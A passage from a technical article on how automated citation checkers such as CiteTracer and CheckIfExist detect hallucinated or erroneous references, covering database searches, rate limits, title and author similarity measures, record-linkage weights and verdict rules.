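3. It queries eight scholarly sources in parallel: arXiv, DBLP, Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, the ACL Anthology (a collection of papers on language processing), Europe PMC and PubMed. It keeps up to five candidates from each.
4. It searches the web and tries to extract bibliographic records from the pages it finds.

After each stage, CiteTracer compares the reference with all the candidates found so far. It stops early only if they support the verdict that the reference is real. If they suggest an error or are inconclusive, it goes on to the next stage.

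For the constructed reference, the second stage would return Emsley's editorial, which doesn't match. The third should add Walters and Wilder's article, which comes closer but has a different second author, year and volume. CiteTracer would keep both candidates and search the web before reaching a verdict. By contrast, version 1 of İlter's study stopped as soon as a DOI resolved.

The stopping rule makes sense because one good record can confirm a reference, while a mismatch may only mean that the right record is in another database. However, bad references take the most work to check because they go through every stage. The rule also doesn't protect against false confirmations, since CiteTracer skips the remaining stages once it accepts a reference. The error may then enter the cache and affect other bibliographies.

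A cascade can go wrong when the first search always returns something. In Abbonato's pseudocode for CheckIfExist, the program requests three results from Crossref and searches Semantic Scholar if there are none. Crossref nearly always returns some, so that condition will seldom apply. A second condition sends the reference to Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the best Crossref result scores below 70 or shows any discrepancy.

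That should help with an arXiv paper that Crossref doesn't have. But the pseudocode keeps the unrelated Crossref record as the best match and uses the other databases to compare author lists. It treats an author as suspect unless all three results list them. Even if Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex both find the right paper, its real authors aren't in the Crossref record, so the program could report them as possibly fabricated. The software itself may handle this differently. A safer design would pool the results from every database and choose the best match among them.

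### Failed requests, missing records and works that don't exist

A search that produces no match can have several causes, and they have very different implications for the reference.

| What happened | What it shows | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| The request timed out, or returned code 429 or a code in the 500s | Nothing about the work | Wait and retry, then record a failed request |
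| Crossref returned 404 for a DOI | Crossref has no record under that DOI | Find out whether another agency registered it |
| The search worked, but no result was close | The database probably lacks the work | Record a completed search and try another database |
| Searches worked in every suitable database, but no result was close | The work may not exist | Report which databases it searched |

Code 429 means that the program has sent too many requests, and codes in the 500s mean that the server has a problem. A badly written program may treat either as an empty result. If it also goes through a long bibliography too fast, the later references will look invented even if they are real. Crossref advises waiting longer after each failed attempt and storing the results of successful requests to avoid repeating them. A checker shouldn't store a failed request as "not found", because later checks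 would reuse the error.

No database returns a code for "this work does not exist", so a checker can only infer it from completed searches. How reliable that inference is depends on how well the databases cover that kind of work. If a recent physics article is missing from Crossref, arXiv and OpenAlex, that is strong evidence against it, but the same result means very little for a 1970s thesis in Portuguese. If a request fails in a database that could have shown whether the work exists, the reference should remain unresolved.

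### What the databases leave out

In Tkaczyk's 2018 test, about 40% of the 2,000 reference strings had no matching record in Crossref. The publishers had supplied no DOI for these references, which makes them more likely than others to cite unregistered works, and Crossref has grown since. Still, a checker that used only Crossref and labeled every missing work fabricated would have mislabeled hundreds of real ones.

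Books and theses often cause matching errors. Many books have an ISBN but no DOI, and many theses exist only in a university's repository, so a search may return a related publication instead. Tkaczyk found cases where the method returned a book instead of one of its chapters, or a conference paper instead of a thesis. A thesis and a paper drawn from it can share an author and much of a title, so a correct reference to the thesis may look like an inaccurate reference to the paper. Library catalogues and thesis repositories are better places to look for such works.

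A word search also fails to find a work in another language when the reference has an English translation of the title and the database record has only the original, or the reverse. Semantic search might match the two titles, but the name of OpenAlex's model, GTE Large EN, suggests that it was built for English.

Recent preprints may be on arXiv before other databases have a record, so a checker should query arXiv directly. Most scholarly databases don't cover newspaper articles or websites. Lechowicz's *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era* describes a checker that uses DOIs, Crossref, arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It often verifies most of a bibliography automatically, but it can't directly verify news stories or web pages, so a person has to check those.

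Benchmarks can hide these gaps. Li and colleagues built their main test set from records in Crossref, DBLP, the ACL Anthology and other sources that CiteTracer searches. Crossref and DBLP supplied about three quarters of the records in their breakdown. Almost every real work in the test was therefore in at least one of the databases, which won't be true of an ordinary history bibliography.

### Rate limits

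Crossref changed its limits on 21 July 2026 so that searches now have lower limits than single lookups, as *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) explains. The current figures, from Crossref's *Access and authentication*, are:

| Type of access | DOI lookups per second | Searches per second | Requests at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 5 | 1 | 1 |
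| With an email address | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Paid | 150 | 150 | No limit |

Searching Crossref alone for a bibliography of 60 references without DOIs will therefore take an anonymous user at least a minute. CheckIfExist leaves 800 milliseconds between references, so it could send up to 1.25 searches a second, which is now slightly too fast for an anonymous user.

CiteTracer has a larger version of the same problem. By default it can process 16 papers at once and 16 references within each, so up to 256 references could be waiting for Crossref at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that heavy use can trigger rate limits and reduce the evidence the checker collects. Verdicts could then depend on how busy the system was, unless the program delays requests or reports the ones that failed.

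OpenAlex now requires a free API key and limits requests through an allowance of credits. OpenAlex's *API keys required starting Feb 13 (and some new endpoints!)* gives rough figures of one credit for a single record and ten for a list. Looking up an identifier first is therefore more efficient on both services, but the checker still has to search if the record doesn't fit the reference.

A checker with many bibliographies can download the data and search it locally. Crossref publishes a file of its records once a year, and the 2026 edition has nearly 180 million. Semantic Scholar also offers downloadable datasets, which its tutorial, *Semantic Scholar API*, recommends for users who need more requests than an API key allows. A local copy has no rate limit, but it goes out of date. Crossref had over 186 million records by late July 2026, so its file lacked at least six million of them. The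 checker should search the API for recent works before reporting them as missing.

### How an invented work gets an entry in Google Scholar

A search can also seem to confirm a work that nobody wrote. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay traces part of the problem to how Google Scholar counts citations. Like other citation indexes, it collects publications, extracts their references and tries to match each one to a work it already has. When it can't find a match, it may create a new entry from the reference alone, labelled "[CITATION]".

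Google Scholar has entries for some works even though it has never found the documents themselves. These entries often describe real works, such as print-only books or blog posts that scholars have cited, including some of Tay's own. But because no document is needed, an invented reference can get an entry too. Tay suspects that several publications have to cite the same work first. The entry then has a citation count like any other, and people who find it may cite the work without trying to read it.

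Tay's main example is a paper that doesn't exist but had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors had published on similar subjects, which made it more believable. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay thinks people probably made the original mistake, perhaps by confusing two papers or copying a reference carelessly. But the citing papers came from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong.

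When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and gave as evidence a web page from a journal that had cited the paper. A paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake after finding a social media post about it, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that they can match to works in their indexes, so they don't create entries of this kind. But if their matching is too loose, they may attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gains a citation, and the link makes the invented reference look checked.

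Any checker that searches the open web is exposed to this problem, including CiteTracer in its last stage. Li and colleagues' main benchmark probably won't reveal it, because they altered its references for the test, and other pages are unlikely to have cited those versions. A checker can reduce the risk by accepting only pages that provide the work or come from its publisher, not pages that merely list it in a bibliography. Apparent library records need the same care. According to Tay, some journal platforms link each reference to the reader's library, and the link can open what looks like a genuine catalogue entry for a work that doesn't exist, with an option to request a copy.

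## Comparing titles, authors, years and venues

Suppose the search has returned Walters and Wilder's article as a candidate for the constructed reference. Some of the differences between the two will be mistakes, but others will come from citation styles, database conventions or PDF extraction. The comparison has to allow for these other differences and still detect the mistakes.

### Normalisation

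Before comparing two strings, a checker normalises them by removing differences that shouldn't count. It usually converts both to lower case, deletes punctuation and LaTeX commands, and strips accents.

Two names that look identical may differ as strings because Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. A conversion called NFKD splits such characters into letter and accent, and the program can then delete the accents, so that "İlter" becomes "Ilter". NFKD also turns the joined "fi" that PDFs often contain into two ordinary letters. It doesn't change "ø" or "ß", which Unicode treats as letters in their own right. Deleting accents also turns "Müller" into "Muller", which still differs from the "Mueller" that another source may have.

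CheckIfExist removes every character that isn't a letter or a digit, so hyphens don't affect the match. If it removes spaces too, a title that lost its spaces in a PDF will still match perfectly. *academic-refchecker*, the software package for the RefChecker tool, also treats "pre-trained" and "pretrained" as the same word.

Such rules can also remove real differences. Removing punctuation turns "C++" in a title into "C". If the program keeps only the letters a to z, every Chinese title becomes an empty string, so any two of them can falsely match. RapidFuzz, a string-comparison library that several checkers use, has a variant of its basic measure that prevents this by returning 0 for two empty strings.

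Subtitles are harder to normalise. A reference may leave one out, and some databases store it in a separate field. Cutting every title at the colon would reduce Emsley's to "ChatGPT", which is too general to identify the paper. It is safer to compare titles both with and without their subtitles, and to require closer agreement in the other fields if only the short forms match.

### Counting edits

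The most common measure of title similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

The constructed title has "references" where the real one has "citations". Both words end in "s", and turning "reference" into "citation" takes eight substitutions and a deletion, so the distance is 9. The longer title has 75 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 9/75 = 0.88. Without spaces it has 66 characters, and the similarity falls to about 0.86.

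In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used this measure on papers from six language-processing conferences. They looked at references that mentioned the ACL conferences or arXiv, and flagged a reference as suspicious if its title scored below 0.9 against every title in their databases. They found 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference, but when they checked by hand, only 295 of these contained a hallucinated one. They attribute some of the false positives to OCR and parsing errors and to the limits of character matching. The constructed title would also have scored below 0.9, although it plainly refers to a real article.

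A lower threshold would accept it, but would also accept some wrong papers. For example, "Management of hypothyroidism in pregnancy" and "Management of hyperthyroidism in pregnancy" are possible titles for papers on opposite conditions, an underactive and an overactive thyroid. The titles are only two edits apart, and the longer has 42 characters, so their similarity is 0.95. Any threshold on this measure low enough to accept the constructed title would also accept this pair.

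In a similar example from GPTZero's engineers, two titles of the same book, *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, have a Levenshtein similarity of 0.80. That is lower than the 0.84 between *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* and the incorrect title "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo". According to Shmatko and Esau, GPTZero therefore combines string similarity with a language model's judgment and labels each pair of fields as a match, a partial match, no match or unknown.

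### Comparing words and meanings

RapidFuzz's basic measure, `ratio`, resembles Levenshtein similarity but allows only insertions and deletions, so a substitution counts as two edits. The library divides the number of edits by the combined length of the strings. `token_sort_ratio` sorts each string's words alphabetically before applying `ratio`. `token_set_ratio` separates the words the strings share from the rest, and gives the maximum score if all the words of one string occur in the other.

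The next table gives scores from 0 to 1 for three pairs, calculated from the definitions of these measures after converting the text to lowercase and removing punctuation.

| Measure | Constructed title and real title | "Hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism" titles | "ChatGPT" and Emsley's full title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein similarity | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| `ratio` | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
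| `token_sort_ratio` | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| `token_set_ratio` | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A threshold that suits one measure may not suit another. The constructed title scores lowest after sorting because "references" and "citations" move to different places in the alphabetical list. The set comparison gives full marks despite the missing subtitle. However, it would also give "ChatGPT" full marks against Walters and Wilder's title, or any other title that contains the word, so it is only safe for titles with enough distinctive words.

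*BibTeX Verifier*, a browser-based checker, uses the sorted comparison with a default threshold of 82 out of 100. It advises people who often cite works with subtitles or translated titles to lower this to about 75. The lower threshold may help with a short subtitle, but not with one as long as Emsley's.

Embedding similarity applies the idea behind OpenAlex's semantic search to two titles. It turns each title into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. It can match titles that use synonyms, and translations if the model has learned both languages, but two different papers about thyroid disease in pregnancy may also score very high. Embeddings are therefore more useful for finding candidate matches than for confirming them.

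A language model can also compare the fields directly. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi et al., 2026) uses Levenshtein similarity only to decide whether a candidate record is close enough to consider. A language model then compares the reference with the record, lists the main differences and gives a score from 0 to 10. It should treat a change from "hypo" to "hyper" as more serious than most two-letter differences. But it may overlook a changed digit, which a character comparison always finds.

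### Splitting and matching names

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) compares only titles. Its developers argue that references usually give the title in full, whereas authors and venues are too often abbreviated or incomplete to match reliably. That is a good reason to search by title, but a checker that compares nothing else will accept a real title with entirely invented authors. Titles can also be unreliable, as Tkaczyk (2022) points out, because some references have no title and others give one that differs from the title of the cited work.

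The AtomGPT checker's results show how much comparing author names can add to comparing titles. When Neralla and colleagues gave it 100 fabricated references, the titles scored 62 out of 100 on average against the closest real paper. Among the 66 references that the checker rated "likely hallucinated", it found authors in 47, and 45 of those had an author score below 30. This is partly because the author score contributes to the rating. The test included no correct references, so it can't show how often abbreviations or odd name formats give real papers low author scores.

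To compare names, a checker first has to find the surnames. A simple rule takes whatever comes before the comma, or the last word if there is no comma. This gets "Walters" from both "Walters, W. H." and "W. H. Walters", but it also gets "Márquez" from "Gabriel García Márquez", whose surname is "García Márquez". It gets the given name from a Chinese or Hungarian name written surname first, and "Organization" from "World Health Organization". For group authors, the checker has to compare the whole name, and even that fails if the reference names only a physics collaboration and the record lists its thousands of members.

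Since many citation styles reduce first names to initials, "L. Chen" has to match both Lin Chen and Laura Chen. Checkers often compare only surnames for this reason. But Abbonato notes that some hallucinated references in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, contained first names guessed from an author's initials, which a surname comparison can't detect. A better rule would compare full first names if both sources give them and initials otherwise.

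Surnames also vary in spelling. Jaro-Winkler similarity is a common choice for short strings such as names. Its first part, the Jaro similarity, counts the characters that two strings share at nearly the same position. If there are *m* of these, and *t* is half the number of them that come in a different order, then:

Jaro = ⅓ × (*m* ÷ length of first string + *m* ÷ length of second string + (*m* − *t*) ÷ *m*)

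Winkler's addition raises the Jaro score if the names start with the same letters. For each shared starting letter, up to four, it usually adds a tenth of the difference between the Jaro score and 1.

In the misspelling "Tkazcyk" for "Tkaczyk", all seven letters match and two have changed places, so *t* is 1 and the Jaro score is 0.95. Three shared opening letters raise it to 0.97. Levenshtein similarity would be only 0.71, because swapping two letters takes two substitutions. But "Chen" and "Cheng", which are different surnames, score 0.96 on Jaro-Winkler. The measure works even less well on long titles, because it matches characters that are up to almost half the string's length apart, so unrelated titles share many letters by chance.

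All of these measures can fail on transliterated names. "Chebyshev" and "Tschebyscheff" are English and German spellings of the same Russian name, but their Levenshtein similarity is 0.62. A list of known variants works better, as does matching by ORCID (a researcher identifier) if both sources include one.

### Which list to start from

Once the checker can match individual names, it can ask two questions about the author lists. It can ask what share of the record's authors appear in the reference, or what share of the reference's authors appear in the record. The answers differ if one list is longer. With Walters and Wilder's article as the record, they are:

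| Authors in the reference | Record's authors found in the reference | Reference's authors found in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Walters, Wilder | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Walters, Chen | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Walters, Wilder, Chen | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Walters et al. | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The third row matters most for detecting fabrication. The reference lists both real authors, so it gets a perfect score on the first question even though its third author, Chen, is invented. Only the second question detects the invented author. The fourth row shows the opposite problem, where a reference loses points on the first question for using "et al." correctly.

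AtomGPT's checker addresses the second question. CheckIfExist addresses the first by searching the reference string for each surname in the record. If it simply matches letters, it would find an author called Li inside the word "bibliographic". CheckIfExist tests separately for added authors by looking for capitalised words in the reference that aren't part of the title, the journal name or a real author's surname. This test would flag "Chen", but it might also flag a full first name or a publisher's city unless the program makes exceptions for them.

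BibTeX Verifier compares only the first author's surname, so all four rows of the table would pass.

It is best to check for authors missing from either the reference or the record, and to treat the two cases differently. An author who appears only in the reference contradicts the record, but one who appears only in the record may have been left out deliberately, and the omission is not an error if the reference has "et al.". *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, similarly doesn't classify a reference with missing authors as hallucinated unless the reference also contains false information.

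A shortened author list leaves less to check. Sakai and colleagues' conference study includes a published reference that lists its authors as "Y. Zhang and Others". Zhang is such a common surname that a match on it proves little, and a parser that doesn't recognise the phrase could treat "Others" as a second author. Matching names doesn't check their order, so the checker should also confirm that the reference lists the record's first author first.

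### Allowing for different years

*reference check*, the documentation of a tool for checking bibliographies, classifies a year that is off by one as a minor mismatch and probably a false alarm. The constructed reference has 2022 and the record has 2023, so its error would fall into this class. This tolerance prevents false alarms for articles with different online and print dates, but it also hides real mistakes.

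For preprints, a tolerance of one year is often too small. Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* describes a method for linking the two versions of a paper. The method gives full marks for the year if the article appeared no more than one year before the preprint and no more than three years after it, and zero otherwise. It averages this score with the similarity of the titles and authors. In a test on 3,000 journal articles, half of them with known preprints, 99% of the links it returned were correct, and it found 95% of the links it should have found. A window of several years works here because the titles and authors also have to be similar.

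A checker shouldn't apply the wide window to every reference. If it finds both versions of a paper, it can accept either version's year. This would catch the year 2022 in the constructed reference, unless Walters and Wilder's article had a version from that year. But a checker can't count on the databases to link the versions. Publishers hadn't supplied 330,826 of the 641,950 links in Crossref's dataset, which covers preprints up to August 2023. The checker may have to search again by title and author to find the other version.

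### Venue names and several published versions

Abbreviations make venue names hard to compare as strings. "Sci Rep" and "Scientific Reports" are the same journal but have a Levenshtein similarity of 0.39, while "Journal of Physics A" and "Journal of Physics B" are different journals with a similarity of 0.95. A table of official names and abbreviations solves most of this problem, as does comparing ISSNs if the checker can find one for each venue.

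A paper may also have several correct venues. It can appear on arXiv, then at a conference, and later in a longer version in a journal. *reference check* treats a mismatch between "NeurIPS 2023" and "arXiv" as minor, which is sensible if the title and authors agree. But if the reference names a journal in which no known version of the paper appeared, the venue may be invented, and the checker should report the difference even though it may have missed a version.

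The venue alone is weak evidence of fabrication. In AtomGPT's test, the parser found a venue in only 44 of the 100 references. The six fabrications that the checker passed as verified had a lower average venue score (22) than those it rated "likely hallucinated" (34). With so few passed, that difference may well be chance, but the scores didn't separate the two groups.

The wording of a venue is sometimes more informative than its similarity score. Sakai and colleagues found a published reference that gave a wrong number for an arXiv preprint and included the words "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024". That phrase would give a reader reason to look the paper up, even though a similarity measure would treat it as a few extra characters.

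### Lechowicz's deterministic checker

Lechowicz built *citation-checker* after reviewing a manuscript that cited a well-known paper under the wrong first author. Checking the whole bibliography by hand took about 40 minutes and suggested that most of the references were hallucinated. The program uses fixed rules and no language model, so the same database records always produce the same verdict.

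It looks up any DOI or arXiv number first and searches by title only if necessary. After normalising the text with NFKD and removing LaTeX commands, it compares three core fields:

- The titles must score at least 85 on RapidFuzz's `ratio`.
- Each author needs a score of at least 80 on `token_sort_ratio` with the closest name in the other list. A score between 55 and 80 produces only a warning.
- The years must be identical.

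If a search without the DOI found Walters and Wilder's article, the constructed title would pass with a score of 90. The author name Chen should fail the author comparison, and the wrong year alone would trigger the label "MISMATCH". The exact-year rule catches an error here that a one-year tolerance would miss. But it will also flag a correct reference to a 2023 article if the database returns the 2022 preprint.

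The sorted comparison allows for names in either order, but it can score two different initials higher than an initial and a matching full name. "R. Smith" against "Robert Smith" scores 70, which gives a warning even though they may well be the same person. "R. Smith" against "B. Smith" scores 88 and passes, though they are probably different people. Surname length also affects the score, so "A. Lechowicz" against "Adam Lechowicz" scores 85 and passes. Comparing surnames and initials separately would avoid these problems.

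The program reports a failed request as "ERROR" and a completed search without a match as "NOT_FOUND". It labels software, datasets and government reports "GREY_LITERATURE" and doesn't search the academic databases for them. Lechowicz says that newspaper articles need a manual check, but according to the documentation of version 1.0.1, the program also fetches pages from major news sites and compares their titles with the references.

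### Misra and Udandarao's three stages

Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)*, describe a checker that uses a language model only for the cases that simpler methods leave open:

1. It looks for an exact match of title and first author. If it finds one with confidence, it labels the reference valid.
2. It searches for close matches to the remaining references with Levenshtein and Jaro-Winkler similarity, embeddings and BM25, a ranking formula that gives more weight to rare words.
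3. A small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compares the reference with the best candidates and labels it valid, partially valid or hallucinated. It considers the title, authors and year.

The constructed reference would fail the first stage because one title word was changed. The second stage should find Walters and Wilder's article, and the third should detect the different co-author and year and label the reference partially valid. If the title had been correct, the first stage would have accepted the reference despite its invented co-author. An exact match on title and first author is good evidence that a work exists, but it is not evidence that the other fields are correct.

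Misra and Udandarao tested the stages on about 200 references from three language models. Exact lookup detected about 65% of the hallucinations. Adding fuzzy search raised this to about 75%, but similar titles and author combinations caused some false alarms. With a language model added to the checker, about 80% of the references it flagged were hallucinated. Each of the three tested models hallucinated between 12% and 21% of its references, so the sample probably contained only about 30 hallucinations, and fuzzy search caught about three more than exact lookup. The abstract also doesn't explain why exact lookup missed a third of the hallucinations, since an invented title should have no exact match.

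## Combining the field comparisons into a verdict

Compared with Walters and Wilder's article, the constructed reference has a nearly correct title, one of the two authors and the right journal, but the wrong year, volume and DOI. A checker can turn this mixed result into a verdict by adding up the field scores, weighting each agreement by how often it would occur by chance, or keeping the fields separate and applying rules to the pattern of matches and mismatches.

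### CheckIfExist's confidence score

CheckIfExist scores each field from 0 to 100. If the title scores above 80 and the authors below 90, it starts from the title score and subtracts half of what the authors fall short by, according to Abbonato:

confidence = title − 0.5 × (100 − authors)

The constructed title scores about 86 with spaces removed, or 88 with them kept. One of the record's two surnames appears in the reference, so the author field scores 50. The confidence is therefore about 61 to 63.

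For BibTeX entries that agree well in every field, the program instead averages the title, author, journal and year scores. It adds up to 10 points if several databases confirm the authors. It then subtracts penalties for any problems it has found:

| Problem | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Title mismatch | 20 |
| Author mismatch | 20 |
| Journal discrepancy | 10 to 20 |
| Each author who appears to be fake | 10 to 20 |

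The constructed reference would lose 20 points for the author mismatch and 10 to 20 for Chen, leaving 21 to 33. It would lose another 20 if the program counts one changed word as a title mismatch.

In Abbonato's pseudocode, however, the program reports that a work exists if the score before penalties is above 50, so the penalties don't affect this result. If this is the score from the formula, the program would report that the constructed reference exists, with low confidence and a warning about its authors. A user who looks only at "exists" would miss the problem.

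A strong title match can make up for almost any author list. When the title matches exactly, the confidence is 50 plus half the author score. If a reference lists one of a paper's ten authors alongside nine invented people, the confidence is 55, which passes. If every listed author is invented, the confidence is exactly 50, which just fails.

Even that reference could pass because of the bonus for confirmed authors. If a reference scores below 70, the program runs the fallback searches and adds 10 points if at least two authors appear in the records from all three databases. The pseudocode compares the databases' author lists with one another, not with the reference's. A reference with an exact title and only invented authors would therefore rise to 60 if the databases agree on the paper's real authors. The constructed reference would rise to between 71 and 73.

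Abbonato describes the thresholds and penalties as empirically calibrated on valid references and known hallucinations, but doesn't report the references or any test results.

### The AtomGPT checker's weighted total

The checker on AtomGPT.org gives each field a fixed weight. Neralla and colleagues give the formula:

total = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

The checker calculates this total for each candidate from Semantic Scholar and keeps the highest. It rates a reference "verified" at 80 points or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

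With a title score of 88, the constructed reference gets 52.8 points for its title, 12.5 for its authors and 15 for its venue. The total is 80.3, so the checker would rate it "verified". A title score of 86 would lower the total to 79.1 and the rating to "partial". The wrong year affects neither rating, because the checker records whether the year matches but leaves it out of the total.

The 100 fabricated references in Neralla and colleagues' test came from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero's software had flagged these references and GPTZero's staff had confirmed them by hand, so the set contains no fabrications that the software missed. The author averages in the table cover only the references in which the parser found authors.

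| Rating | References | Average title score | Average author score | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely hallucinated | 66 | 45.9 | 3.5 | 33.3 |
| Partial | 28 | 93.6 | 8.1 | 69.4 |
| Verified | 6 | 98.8 | 60.4 | 88.5 |

Neralla and colleagues conclude that mismatched authors expose most fabrications. The evidence is clearest in the "partial" group, whose titles were so close to real ones that a check of titles alone would have passed most of them. In the "likely hallucinated" group, inexact titles must also have contributed to the rating, because an exact title earns 60 points by itself, enough to keep a reference out of that group even if all its authors are invented.

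Some of the 66 may also be a result of rate limiting. When Semantic Scholar returned nothing because it was limiting requests, the checker gave the reference a score of zero, which counts as "likely hallucinated". This looks like a correct detection in a set of fabrications, but a real paper would get the same rating.

The scores of the six fabrications that passed were:

| Title | Authors | Venue | Total |
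|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | not found | 83.3 |
| 100 | 75 | 14 | 80.9 |
| 100 | 100 | not found | 100 |
| 100 | not found | not found | 100 |
| 92.9 | not found | 30 | 83.4 |
| 100 | 33.3 | not found | 83.3 |

A missing field gets the title's score, so the missing venue in the first row earned the full 15 points. Without those points, the total would have been 68.3 and the rating "partial".

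Neralla and colleagues suggest giving the author score more weight or withholding the "verified" rating when that score is poor. If the checker withheld the rating whenever the author score was below 50 or missing, four of the six would become "partial". The rule would also downgrade an unknown number of correct references whose authors the parser missed.

### Weights from probabilities

Neralla and colleagues call their total probabilistic record linkage, a statistical method for deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing when they share no reliable identifier. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out its mathematical theory in 1969. Their weights are derived from how often fields agree, whereas AtomGPT's are fixed percentages.

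The method needs two probabilities for each field, which Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, calls the m- and u-probabilities. For a reference checker, *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the reference and the record describe the same work, and *u* is the probability that it agrees if they describe different works. The weights are:

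- if the field agrees, log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)
- if it disagrees, log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), Fellegi and Sunter showed that the best procedure amounts to a likelihood ratio test. It compares how probable the observed agreements are if the records match with how probable they are if the records don't. An agreement that rarely happens by chance, such as a shared long title, gets a large weight, and a shared year gets a small one. Each increase of 1 in the total weight doubles the ratio in favour of "same work".

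The following table applies this to the constructed reference and Walters and Wilder's record. All the probabilities are illustrative, and nearly identical titles count as agreeing. It uses two values of *u*, one for records picked at random from a database and one for records that a title search returned.

| Field | Result | *m* | *u*, random record | Weight | *u*, title search | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
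| Title | agrees | 0.95 | 0.000001 | +19.9 | 0.2 | +2.2 |
| First author | agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | 0.02 | +5.6 |
| Other authors | disagree | 0.90 | 0.001 | −3.3 | 0.02 | −3.3 |
| Year | disagrees | 0.90 | 0.04 | −3.3 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Venue | agrees | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 | 0.1 | +3.2 |
| Total | | | | +33.0 | | +4.7 |

With the first set of values, the agreements and disagreements are about 8.5 billion times as probable if the reference and the record describe the same work as if they describe different works. With the second set, they are only about 26 times as probable. Both calculations compare the same reference and record, but a similar title is weak evidence of a match when the search selected the record for its title.

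Murray discusses this problem for any system that discards unlikely pairs before comparing the rest. The remaining pairs resemble each other more than random pairs do, even when they don't match, so *u* is higher among them. If the system keeps only pairs that agree on some test, that test can't help separate matches from non-matches among them. CiteCheck's minimum title similarity for candidates is such a test, so it would be a mistake to count it again as evidence for a match, although a stricter title comparison could still help. Murray mentions an earlier proposal to estimate *u* from all pairs, including the discarded ones, but prefers a model of only the remaining pairs.

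A second problem is that language models tend to guess plausible years and venues, so an invented reference will agree in these fields with an unrelated record about the same subject more often than a random pair would. If *u* for the venue rises from 0.001 to 0.2, the weight of a matching venue falls from 9.8 to 2.2.

The simple version of the method also assumes that, once we know whether the records match, each field agrees or disagrees independently of the others. This is doubtful even for sound references. If a reference cites a preprint and the database returns the journal article, the year and venue will often both differ for the same reason. With the random-record values, the method would subtract 6.6 points, as if these were two separate errors.

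Fabricated references probably violate the independence assumption too. Li and colleagues found that the fabricated references CiteTracer correctly detected in real conference submissions triggered an average of 2.24 error codes each. Murray notes that log-linear models can represent such dependence, but they need enough examples to estimate how the errors combine.

As with Crossref's search-based matching, a good total identifies the record but doesn't show that the reference is free of errors. The constructed reference gets a positive total because it comes from Walters and Wilder's article and its invented co-author reduces the total by only 3.3.

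### Field profiles without a total

CiteTracer first uses fixed rules to normalise each field and label it a match, a mismatch or missing. It doesn't calculate a total. If a single candidate matches every field in the reference, CiteTracer accepts the reference without using a language model.

Requiring one candidate to match every field matters for chimeric references. If a checker took each field's best match from any candidate, the constructed reference's DOI would match Emsley's record and its journal would match Walters and Wilder's. When the reference is compared with Walters and Wilder's record alone, its journal and article number match, but its title, authors, year, volume and DOI don't.

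When the rules leave differences unresolved, a language model classifies each one as an acceptable variation, a gap in the record, a gap in the reference or a real contradiction. For example, it may classify "EMNLP" as an acceptable variation when the record spells out the conference's full name.

The resulting profile determines which of three specialised judges, also language models, assesses the reference. One handles format differences, another plausible but unconfirmed details, and the third contradictions and missing evidence. The judges return a verdict of "real", "potential" or "hallucinated" and list the fields at fault.

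Under the instructions, a matching title can rarely make up for a wrong author. The verdict must be "hallucinated" if the reference includes a surname that the record lacks, lists the authors in a different order, or omits some of them without "et al." The constructed reference would fail because of Chen alone. A reference whose only error is the year also gets the same verdict as a fully fabricated one, although the error codes distinguish them.

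The profile records missing information separately. Suppose a reference gives volume 35 for a NeurIPS paper and no database lists a volume. If the title, authors, year and venue all match, CiteTracer labels the reference "potential", because nothing confirms or contradicts the volume. AtomGPT's checker has no equivalent label.

Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 references that they made from real records, most of them with deliberate changes. With BibTeX input, the results were:

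| Correct label | Rated real | Rated potential | Rated hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (1,023) | 965 | 24 | 34 |
| Potential (271) | 0 | 271 | 0 |
| Hallucinated (1,156) | 2 | 0 | 1,154 |

Of another 957 references that conference chairs had flagged as fabricated, CiteTracer rated 929 as "hallucinated", 28 as "potential", and none as real.

When Li and colleagues replaced the specialised judges with one general judge, the F1 for "potential", the middle category, fell from 95.8 to 20.8. However, the judging instructions define "potential" the same way as the benchmark, so the high score shows that the specialised judges can apply that definition. Other people might draw the line elsewhere.

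CiteTracer settled most of the benchmark's references without the judges. Li and colleagues report that it settled 3.6% from its cache or by recognising non-academic sources, and another 61.7% with fixed rules. Only 42% of the references were real, so the rules must also have settled some problem references, although the paper describes an early exit only for complete matches. The other 34.7% went to the judges, and judging them took most of the time.

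### CiteCheck's tuned thresholds

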